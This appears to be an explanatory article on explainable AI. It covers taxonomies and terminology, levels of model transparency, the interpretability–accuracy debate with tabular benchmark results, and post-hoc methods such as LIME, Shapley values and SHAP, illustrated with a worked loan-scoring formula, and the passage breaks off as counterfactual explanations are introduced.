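# Taxonomies of Explainable AI and the Work of Putting Explanations into Practice

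## What is explainable AI, and what is a taxonomy of it for?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods meant to let people understand how an AI system works or why it gave a particular output. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a programmer runs a procedure that fits the decision rules to past examples instead of writing them by hand. The resulting system can be accurate even when nobody, including the programmer, can explain why it gave a particular output. In response, researchers have developed many explanation methods, along with taxonomies that sort these methods into categories.

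A small case makes the basic terms concrete. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on three yes/no facts: high income (a), low debt (b) and no late payments (c). Each fact is a *feature*, one of the inputs to the decision, and counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender computes

score = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.2c + 0.2bc

and approves anyone who reaches 0.65. The formula is a *model*, a function that turns features into an output. It is a *trained* model if a fitting procedure chose its numbers from the records of past loans. The last term counts only when b and c are both 1, so low debt and a clean payment record together earn more than the two do separately. An applicant with a high income, heavy debts and some late payments, written (1,0,0), scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The lender refuses the loan, and the refusal is all that the applicant sees.

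To the applicant this model is *opaque*, or a black box, because the applicant can see its result but not how it works. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes two sources of opacity, drawn from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. An owner may keep a system secret even though its makers understand it, or the system may be too complex for any human to follow. The loan formula is opaque only because it is secret, since anyone who had it could check the refusal by hand. A deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units with millions of adjustable numbers or more, is opaque even to people who have all of those numbers. The paper adds that opacity is a matter of degree and depends on what the observer already knows.

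Understanding a decision is usually a step towards something else, as Speith (2022) points out in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* with a similar example of a refused loan. An applicant who knows how the decision was made can judge whether it rested on valid criteria, and can recognise unfair treatment if one of the criteria was a proxy for skin colour.

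### From expert systems to learned models

People wanted programs they could follow long before the current methods existed. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace this wish to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that reason over statements in a formal language, which people could read and correct. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s worked roughly this way, applying if–then rules supplied by specialists.

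MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections, is the best-documented case. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP code, and the group noticed that an English translation would help physicians too. They later added two more commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule behind the question: three facts about the organism already hold, and if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family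 of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal that the rule serves, while HOW shows the evidence for any one of the facts.

This was possible because the reasoning already consisted of readable rules, but the explanations often fell short. MYCIN contained nothing on why a rule was medically sound, which made it a poor teacher, and its replies didn't account for what the questioner knew. The project's members listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They also surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the top requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

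Expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) attributes this partly to their brittleness in the face of real-world complexity. The learned models that replaced them build their own internal representations, so they have no chain of readable rules to print. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned a programme to address this in 2015 and ran the research for four years from 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Eleven teams built explainable models and interfaces, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme was aimed at people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which flagged items to report. Gunning and Aha list the questions such a user has: why the system did that and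 not something else, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

The programme also made the abbreviation XAI popular, though Schwalbe and Finzel find it in a 2004 paper. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, searched the Scopus database and found that interest spread through the research community only from 2017. For the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence", *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports 934 publications in 2022, 1,274 in 2023 and 1,963 in 2024. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports 8,097 for 2025 from a search that paired "machine learning" with "interpretable". One year's growth is unlikely to account for this fourfold difference, and the choice of search words probably explains most of it. In the same count that found 1,963 publications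 for 2024, for example, a search for "interpretable artificial intelligence" found 64.

### Four words for overlapping ideas

The terms interpretability, explainability, transparency and understandability cause most of the confusion. Many authors treat the first two as synonyms, which *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) describes as the general practice. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles reporting user studies, describes the same habit. The articles it reviewed tended to define "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI" with the same few words: system, decision, model, understand and user.

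Authors who separate the terms draw the lines in different places. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat understandability as the basic notion, meaning that a person can grasp what a model does without an account of its internal structure. They call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. They describe interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever a model or method does to clarify its workings. A few lines later, however, they define interpretability as an ability to explain, which seems active. For Schwalbe and Finzel, transparency depends on a person knowing how the model works, and interpretability also requires the person to know what it is for. Transparency and interpretability nearly coincide in the first scheme, but the second allows a model to have one without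 the other. Someone could follow every step of the loan formula without knowing that it decides about loans, and the formula would then be transparent to that person but not interpretable.

Some usages contradict each other. Sokol and Flach note that Zachary Lipton links interpretability with explanations produced after a model is complete, while Rudin reserves the word for models that need no such explanations. They also collect circular definitions, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". They propose defining explainability by its effect, as insights that lead to understanding. Transparency, interpretability and the rest are then properties that allow a system to convey information, which may or may not lead to understanding. A decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a decision, shows the difference. A small tree drawn on a page is transparent and,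 to someone who knows how to read it, explainable. A tree with thousands of branches is also transparent, but hardly anyone can understand it.

### Explainable to whom?

If an explanation is judged by whether people understand it, it matters who those people are. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainable AI, which many later authors take as a starting point. They begin with the dictionary definition of an explanation as details or reasons that make something clear, and observe that which details to give and whether they make anything clear both depend on the listener. They then define explainable AI as AI that produces, for a given audience, "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

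Under this definition, explainability depends on the audience as well as the model. A credit analyst can understand the refusal from the loan formula, but the applicant quite possibly cannot. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that a lay audience may need charts to make sense of even linear regression, one of the simplest models, which adds up weighted features. They also accept that this definition makes explainability harder to measure, because objectively testing whether somebody has understood a model is much harder than counting its parameters. They leave general measures of explanation quality as an open problem.

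Audiences differ in what they want from an explanation as well as in what they can follow. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew nine goals for explainable AI from the literature and matched each to its main audience.

| Goal | What the explanation should help with | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Judging whether the model will act as intended | Domain experts, users affected by decisions |
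| Causality | Finding possible causes to test further | Domain experts, managers and board members, regulators |
| Transferability | Knowing where the model, or what it has captured, can be reused | Domain experts, data scientists |
| Informativeness | Relating the model's output to the user's own decision | All |
| Confidence | Checking that the model is stable and robust | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
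| Fairness | Seeing what influences a result, so as to detect bias | Users affected by decisions, regulators |
| Accessibility | Letting non-specialists take part in improving the model | Product owners, managers, users affected by decisions |
| Interactivity | Letting users query and adjust the model | Domain experts, users affected by decisions |
| Privacy awareness | Seeing what the model has captured and stored | Users affected by decisions, regulators |

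In the literature behind the table, informativeness is by far the most common goal, and transferability comes second. Trustworthiness, which several authors call the primary aim of XAI, has nine references, causality has seven, and privacy awareness has one. Some of the goals also go beyond what an explanation can achieve. A model learns correlations, so explaining how it works can suggest a cause but cannot establish one. Trust is also a doubtful measure of explainability, because a model can be trustworthy without being explainable.

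### Three distinctions that most authors share

Taxonomies of XAI methods have a common core, despite disagreement over terms. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss such taxonomies and found three distinctions that recur across them.

One distinction separates transparent models from post-hoc explanations. People can understand a transparent model as it stands; some authors call it "ante-hoc explainable" or "interpretable by design". A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Linear regression, decision trees and rule-based models usually count as transparent if they are small, but any model with enough rules or parameters becomes a black box. Deep neural networks need post-hoc methods.

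Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers a single output, and a *global* one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For the applicant (1,0,0), a local explanation of the score of 0.5 is that the base is 0.2, income adds 0.3 and the rest adds nothing. A global explanation has to cover all eight possible applicants, of whom the lender approves three, (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). It also has to account for the interaction term, which makes low debt add 0.1 to the score of someone with late payments and 0.3 to the score of someone without, so no single number gives the effect of low debt for every applicant. Speith gives the example of a very large decision tree, where a person may be able to trace one decision through the branches but not understand the whole tree.

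The remaining distinction is how much access a method needs to the model. A *model-agnostic* method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any type of model. A *model-specific* method uses the internals of one type, such as the gradients of a neural network, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. An auditor who could submit test applications and see the scores could use a model-agnostic method without seeing the formula. With three yes/no features, eight applications would cover every possible input. With thirty, it would take more than a billion, so practical model-agnostic methods have to select which inputs to try. The applicant has only one input and one refusal, so cannot use either kind of method.

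These distinctions are largely independent, so a method can be post-hoc, local and model-agnostic at once, though access matters only for post-hoc methods. Some authors add categories between local and global, such as explanations for a "cohort", or group of cases.

### What a taxonomy is for

Schwalbe and Finzel, who merged the terms of more than 50 surveys into a single scheme, say a taxonomy should help people grasp the breadth of the subject, compare methods, and select one for a particular use. A few broad categories are best for a newcomer, but comparing methods requires dimensions that apply to all of them. Selecting a method requires categories that match what a builder knows about the case, such as whether the model's internals are available and how much information the reader of the explanation can absorb.

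Speith doubts that one taxonomy can do all of this, because the range of methods is too wide to fit into a single taxonomy that is still useful. Every taxonomy therefore emphasises some aspects and omits others, and authors keep producing new ones. Speith knew of six papers from 2021 alone. Many taxonomies also treat their categories as mutually exclusive, although a method could belong to several.

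The shared distinctions settle only part of the lender's choice of explanation. An engineer checking the model before release has the formula and wants a global explanation, while the refused applicant needs a local one in plain words. The distinctions do not settle whether the applicant should get a score for each feature or a statement of what change would have brought approval. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to pay off a debt first or wait for a payment record to improve. Schwalbe and Finzel leave this choice to a separate analysis of the use case. They argue only that whoever does the analysis has to know which traits a method can have.

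## When can a model be understood without further tools, and does that cost accuracy?

A model counts as transparent if people can understand it without further tools, but they may understand some aspects of it and not others. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three such aspects, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues used as levels of transparency in their taxonomy.

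*Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and work through every calculation in the whole model in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the loan formula, 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.2c + 0.2bc.

*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, as "0.3 for a high income" does. If the lender replaced income with an anonymous index computed from two hundred account movements, the arithmetic would be just as easy, but nobody could tell what applicants were getting the 0.3 for.

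*Algorithmic transparency* has two meanings. Lipton applies the term to the training procedure. Training a linear model can be proved to reach a single solution, even on new data, but there is no such proof for deep neural networks. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues apply it mainly to the process by which a model turns an input into an output, and require only that people can explore this process with mathematical analysis. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) also uses the second meaning.

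Lipton treats the three notions as parallel. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. The notions then form a scale, and a model can drop to a lower level as it grows.

### How a growing decision tree loses transparency

The lender could swap the formula for a decision tree that makes the same decisions. The tree first checks for late payments and refuses anyone who has them. It approves the remaining applicants if their income is high, and approves those with low income only if their debt is low. Anyone can hold these three checks in mind, so the tree is simulatable.

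If the lender adds features until the tree is ten questions deep, the tree may have 1,024 endpoints, because each further level of questions can double the number. An analyst can no longer take in the whole tree but can still read any one branch as a rule, which makes the tree decomposable. If the lender then adds splits on features such as the ratio of two smoothed spending averages, the analyst can't make sense of single branches either. The tree is then only algorithmically transparent, meaning that people know how it reaches an output and can study it with mathematical tools.

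Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give no sizes at which a tree changes level. Lipton points out that simulatability is ambiguous for trees, because following one applicant down the ten-question tree takes only ten answers, however many endpoints the tree has. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that there is no standard way to measure simulatability. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's output, while the 2020 paper's survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula.

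### Other transparent families

Linear models also move down the scale as they gain features, and their parts can mislead even when they are readable. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presentation also affects how well users understand such models' results. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies ("3 in 10 people").

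Without its last term, the loan formula is a points sheet, the simplest kind of linear model. Everyone starts with 20 points. A high income adds 30, low debt adds 10 and a clean payment record adds 20, and the pass mark is 65. A *generalised additive model* is more flexible because it replaces each fixed number of points with a curve and then adds up the curves. Income might add a lot up to some salary and little beyond it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes points sheets as a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive ones.

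According to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), additive models are readable because they leave out interactions between features. Because of the loan formula's interaction term, 0.2bc, low debt needs two entries on the points sheet, one for applicants with late payments and one for those without. One such pair is easy to tabulate, but thirty features form 435 pairs. Leaving the term out, however, can change decisions. An applicant with a low income, low debt and a clean record scores 70 with the term and passes, but scores 50 without it and fails.

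The remaining families are also readable only under certain conditions. A rule-based model becomes harder to follow as its rules grow in number or length, although more rules usually improve its performance. A *nearest-neighbours* model finds the past applicants most similar to the new one and predicts the outcome most of them had, much as an experienced loan officer might. It stays readable if it uses few neighbours and a simple measure of similarity. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that shows which variables depend on which, such as symptoms on diseases, and is used to calculate probabilities. People can read it as long as the variables and their links make sense to them.

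Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that multi-layer neural networks and *tree ensembles*, which combine the outputs of many trees, reach none of the three levels. Lipton is less willing to judge a model by its family, and suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. This seems right, because if size decides the level of a single tree, it should also matter for an ensemble. A person can work through two trees of three questions each and add their outputs by hand.

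### A testable criterion

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) say that people currently recognise "inherent explainability" by intuition, which they want to replace with a test. They treat any model as a graph, in which nodes perform operations and links carry data between them. Someone who claims that the model is explainable has to divide the graph into parts and give, for each one, a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. That person then has to explain in the same way how the parts combine, until the explanation covers the whole model. The intended audience must be able to understand the hypotheses and must accept the kind of evidence offered.

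The loan formula passes, and the formula itself is the evidence for the hypotheses about its parts and their combination. The hypotheses about the parts are that a high income adds 0.3, low debt 0.1 and a clean record 0.2. The hypothesis about the combination is that these amounts add up, with a further 0.2 when low debt and a clean record occur together.

Merry and colleagues find that five-feature regressions and decision trees can also be understood without further tools. In a tree, each path is a rule, and exactly one path applies to any case. Their main example is PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 features and 3 interaction terms. Merry and colleagues explain each feature, gather the features into four clinical groups, such as demographics and biomarkers, and then explain how the groups combine.

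A regression with 10,000 features probably can't be understood without further tools. Each coefficient is easy to explain, but knowing that 10,000 contributions are added together doesn't give an audience a grasp of the whole model. The model could still be understandable if its features fell into meaningful groups.

Dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, usually cannot be understood without further tools because nobody can find parts to explain. Merry and colleagues calculate that even a small one, with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 1 output, has 336 connections and so about 10<sup>101</sup> possible subsets of connections to search. The real obstacle is that the network's structure doesn't show where its parts begin and end, rather than the number of subsets. A decision tree with 336 branches has just as many subsets, but its structure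 does show its parts. A sparse network, with few connections, might be understandable without further tools.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way. It also leaves the hardest judgement, whether people have understood the explanation, to the audience. For PREDICT, Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with generative AI, checked it themselves against the original publications, and count its acceptance by the paper's readers as evidence that the method works. They report no test with doctors or patients. The criterion is still useful to a regulator, because anyone who calls a model explainable has to produce the explanation. But meeting it doesn't show that the model is good, and Merry and colleagues note that an inherently explainable model can be wrong.

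### The argument over accuracy

Builders would have little reason to use opaque models if transparent ones always predicted as well. The argument for a trade-off between transparency and accuracy is that transparent models are less flexible. A points sheet can only add fixed amounts, while a large neural network can approximate almost any relationship between inputs and output, including those a points sheet can express. If the true relationship is complicated, the points sheet will miss some of it.

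Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour, so it may mislead people about the first. Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and the journal version calls it "a myth" that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that machine learning grew up around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one error may be unacceptable. It recommends always aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one.

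In the loan example, dropping the interaction term changed one applicant's result, but the lender can also choose new points: 1 for a high income, 1 for low debt and 2 for a clean record, with a pass mark of 3. This sheet has no interaction term and makes the same decision as the original formula for all eight possible applicants, although its scores differ. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* describes the general phenomenon, called the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. When there are many such models, one of them may well be simple.

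The way researchers measure accuracy can also hide dangerous mistakes. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. That was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put patients with asthma in danger. Such predictions improve the model's accuracy on held-out records, but a doctor who can read the model might notice the problem.

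Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree with Rudin that complex models are not inherently more accurate, and see no advantage for them where the data are well structured and the features are of high quality. But they expect a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy when the relationship being modelled is complex, the data cover a wide range of possible values, and there are enough data to train a complex model.

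### What the benchmarks show

Evidence is mixed for tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each feature, like the lender's records. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much older finding by Hand that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared mainly additive models and found strong evidence against a trade-off, according to a summary in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026).

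Opaque models have improved since Hand wrote. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. The best neural networks, once tuned and combined, matched or beat *gradient-boosted trees*, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *TabArena* rates models with the Elo system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected win in 91% of comparisons.

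*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings from October 2026 for a larger suite, BeyondArena, which has 98 classification datasets (predicting a category) and 44 regression datasets (predicting a number). The table shows five of the 41 entries. The "avoidable error" is the average share of a model's error that switching to the best entry for each dataset would remove.

| Model | Classification: Elo | Avoidable error | Regression: Elo | Avoidable error |
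|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 918 | 32% | 741 | 25% |
| Random forest (tree ensemble), tuned | 940 | 28% | 917 | 14% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,158 | 21% | 1,162 | 9% |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned | 1,146 | 21% | 1,219 | 7% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model), untuned | 1,405 | 10% | 1,498 | 4% |

The last row is a *tabular foundation model*, a network trained in advance on many tables. It makes predictions for a new table by using that table's labelled rows as examples. Such models now lead both lists.

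On these ratings, CatBoost should beat a linear model on about 80% of classification datasets and 92% of regression datasets, so the simplest transparent models are clearly less accurate on average. But opacity alone adds little accuracy. In classification, the random forest's rating is indistinguishable from the linear model's within the margins of error. Elo ratings also don't reflect the size of each win, and avoidable error is a relative measure, so removing a third of a tiny error may not matter to the lender.

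Linear models are also unrepresentative of transparent models in general. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets, limiting decision trees to a depth of six. In regression, linear models performed worst. The best performers were the *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM), an additive model that learns its curves by boosting, and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits the data. In classification, the methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking, though EBM did slightly better. The methods that optimize most heavily for small models took significantly longer to train, so transparency can also require more computing time.

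Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, and BeyondArena has no additive ones, so neither shows how far EBM trails the leading models. TabArena includes both kinds. In its October 2026 ratings, which cover 51 datasets, no version of EBM is among the top 38 of 99 entries. The lowest rating in that group is 1,340 points, and tuned CatBoost, which is also in it, has 1,389. Good additive models therefore probably lose some accuracy on average against the best opaque ones. This is compatible with Rudin's claim that the loss is not *necessary*. A lender can find out whether it would lose accuracy only by training both kinds on its own records and comparing them.

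### Images and text

The argument that simple models suffice depends on meaningful features, but the raw features of an image are the brightness values of its pixels. In *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, a decision tree three comparisons deep, with 784 pixel values to choose from, identified 50% of handwritten digits correctly. A tree of the same size did much worse with features that people can name, such as the number of corners. Anyone can carry out the pixel tree's three comparisons, but it is unclear why those pixels matter. The pixel tree is therefore simulatable but not decomposable, a combination that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' nested scale does not allow.

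Words have meanings, but a linear model that gives each word a weight soon has as many features as the 10,000-feature regression that Merry and colleagues expect to fail, and it ignores word order. Rudin still lists computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace opaque ones. Such models have to build readable parts into a neural network, though, because a sheet assigning points to individual pixels would not help anyone understand the model.

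## How do methods explain a model after it has been trained?

A builder may keep an opaque model because it predicts better, or because its inputs are pixels or words. People then need a post-hoc explanation. The loan formula is understandable without one, so it is a good test case. Readers can easily compare an explanation method's output with what the formula does.

The refused applicant, (1,0,0), has a high income, heavy debts and some late payments, and scores 0.5 against a pass mark of 0.65. The simplest method is to change one feature, leave the others alone and look at the score. With low debt, the score rises by 0.1 to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. With a clean payment record instead, it rises by 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. Making both changes raises it by 0.5 to 1.0, which is 0.2 more than the two separate rises combined. The extra 0.2 comes from the interaction term, which testing one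 feature at a time misses. Much of the difference between explanation methods is in how they treat this interaction.

### Surrogates

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model fitted to imitate an opaque one. A global surrogate imitates it for all inputs. One example is the tree of three questions that makes the same decisions as the loan formula, although it doesn't reproduce the scores. Few complex models can be imitated by something so small. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) therefore proposed imitating the model only near the case being explained, a method called LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations".

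LIME starts by describing the case in parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes variants of the case by removing parts at random (deleting words or greying out patches) and runs the opaque model on each variant. Finally, it fits a small linear model to the results, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily. In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

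L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L measures how badly g imitates f near the case x:

L = Σ π<sub>x</sub>(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D(x,z)² / σ²)

Here z is a variant, z′ is the list of parts it still has, and D is the variant's distance from the original. The width σ sets how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance. As the penalty, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K features. They choose these features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares.

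LIME outputs a short list of weighted features. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

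LIME assumes that a linear model is a good approximation near the case, and that "near" has been defined sensibly. The loan formula shows how much the second assumption matters. There are only eight possible applicants, so the linear model can be fitted to all of them instead of to random variants. If an applicant's weight falls to a quarter for each feature that differs from (1,0,0), the best fit gives 0.3 for a high income, 0.14 for low debt and 0.24 for a clean record. If the weight falls very steeply, the last two numbers approach 0.1 and 0.2, the results of changing one feature at a time. If it hardly falls at all, they approach 0.2 and 0.3. The choice of σ therefore changes how much of the interaction is attributed to each feature, even though the formula stays the same. With K set to 2, the explanation would leave out low debt.

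Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate will imitate it well. Removing patches of an image also cannot explain behaviour that doesn't depend on any one part, such as a model labelling every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

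### Shapley values and the choice of reference

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. In an explanation, the players are the features. They divide the gap between the model's output for this case and its output for some *reference*. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the output changes as each one joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders:

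φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and n is the total number of features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be "present". The simplest rule gives the features in S the applicant's values and the rest the reference's values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

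Take the ideal applicant, (1,1,1), as the reference. This person scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the gap to explain is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Both applicants have a high income, so income gets 0. Only the order of the other two features matters. If the debt changes first, the score drops from 1.0 to 0.7 (−0.3), and the late payments then take it to 0.5 (−0.2). If the late payments come first, the score drops from 1.0 to 0.6 (−0.4), and the debt then takes it to 0.5 (−0.1). The averages are

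- debt: (−0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.2
- late payments: (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3

and they add up to the gap of −0.5. The two features have split the lost 0.2 of the interaction term equally.

If the reference is instead (0,0,0), an applicant with a low income, heavy debts and late payments, the reference score is 0.2. The refused applicant differs from this person only in income, so income gets the whole gap of +0.3, and debt and late payments get 0. Many uses of this method take an average as the reference instead of one person. The table's third calculation averages over all eight possible applicants.

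| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt | Late payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| (0,0,0) | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Average of all eight | 0.55 | +0.15 | −0.075 | −0.125 | −0.05 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that income had no effect on the score, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that income alone determined it. Both rows are correct because each compares the applicant with a different person. A list of Shapley values is therefore nearly meaningless without its reference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) gives the reference in its credit example, where a random forest predicted default for one loan with a score of 1.00, against a dataset average of 0.53. The loan's current unpaid balance accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 gap.

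Sundararajan and Najmi see the reference as a way to fit the explanation to its purpose. Telling an applicant who was refused and wants advice that age lowered the score helps little. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, the method assigns 0 to age and attributes the whole difference in score to features that the applicant could change. The same choice would hide age discrimination, though, so an applicant who suspects it needs a reference of a different age.

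### SHAP

The best-known version of the method is SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations", which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of one form: a constant plus an amount for each feature that is present. They then set three conditions on the amounts:

- *Local accuracy*: the constant and the amounts add up to the model's output.
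- *Missingness*: an absent feature gets 0.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's amount does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee concluded that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample that changes the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. If the debt always changes first, the loan explanation against (1,1,1) becomes −0.3 for debt and −0.2 for late payments, and this rule also meets the three conditions. Ruling it out requires a further condition, *symmetry*, which gives identical amounts to features that play identical roles. Symmetry was among Shapley's original conditions, so the case for Shapley values still holds, but it needs symmetry as well as the other three.

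LIME generally fails local accuracy. The surrogate that gave 0.14 and 0.24 above scores the applicant at 0.492 instead of 0.5. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression does produce Shapley values if each variant has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n,s) · s · (n − s) ]

where s is the number of features the variant keeps and C(n,s) is the number of ways to choose them. They call this version Kernel SHAP. With ten features, a variant that keeps one of them has a weight of 0.1, one that keeps five has about 0.0014, and one that keeps nine has 0.1 again. Distance from the original case, which sets the weights in LIME, no longer matters. What counts is whether a variant shows a feature acting nearly alone or joining nearly all the others. The weights of the full case and the empty one are infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both.

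SHAP also defines a feature's absence differently from Baseline Shapley. It sets v(S) to the model's average output over cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S. This is hard to compute exactly, so practical versions often assume that features are independent, though in real records they rarely are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that independence is also the condition under which this definition agrees with the simpler one of filling in reference values.

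When features are correlated, the averaging definition can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten measurements, but the other seven also received non-zero credit. Similarly, if a postcode predicts heavy debt, it gets credit even when it isn't in a lender's formula, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that the lender scores people by where they live. Filling in reference values avoids this problem, but it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of payment records. The better definition depends on whether one wants to know how the formula works or what can be inferred about the score from a feature.

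### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant may care less about dividing up the score than about getting the loan. A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They look for the smallest such change by solving

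min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

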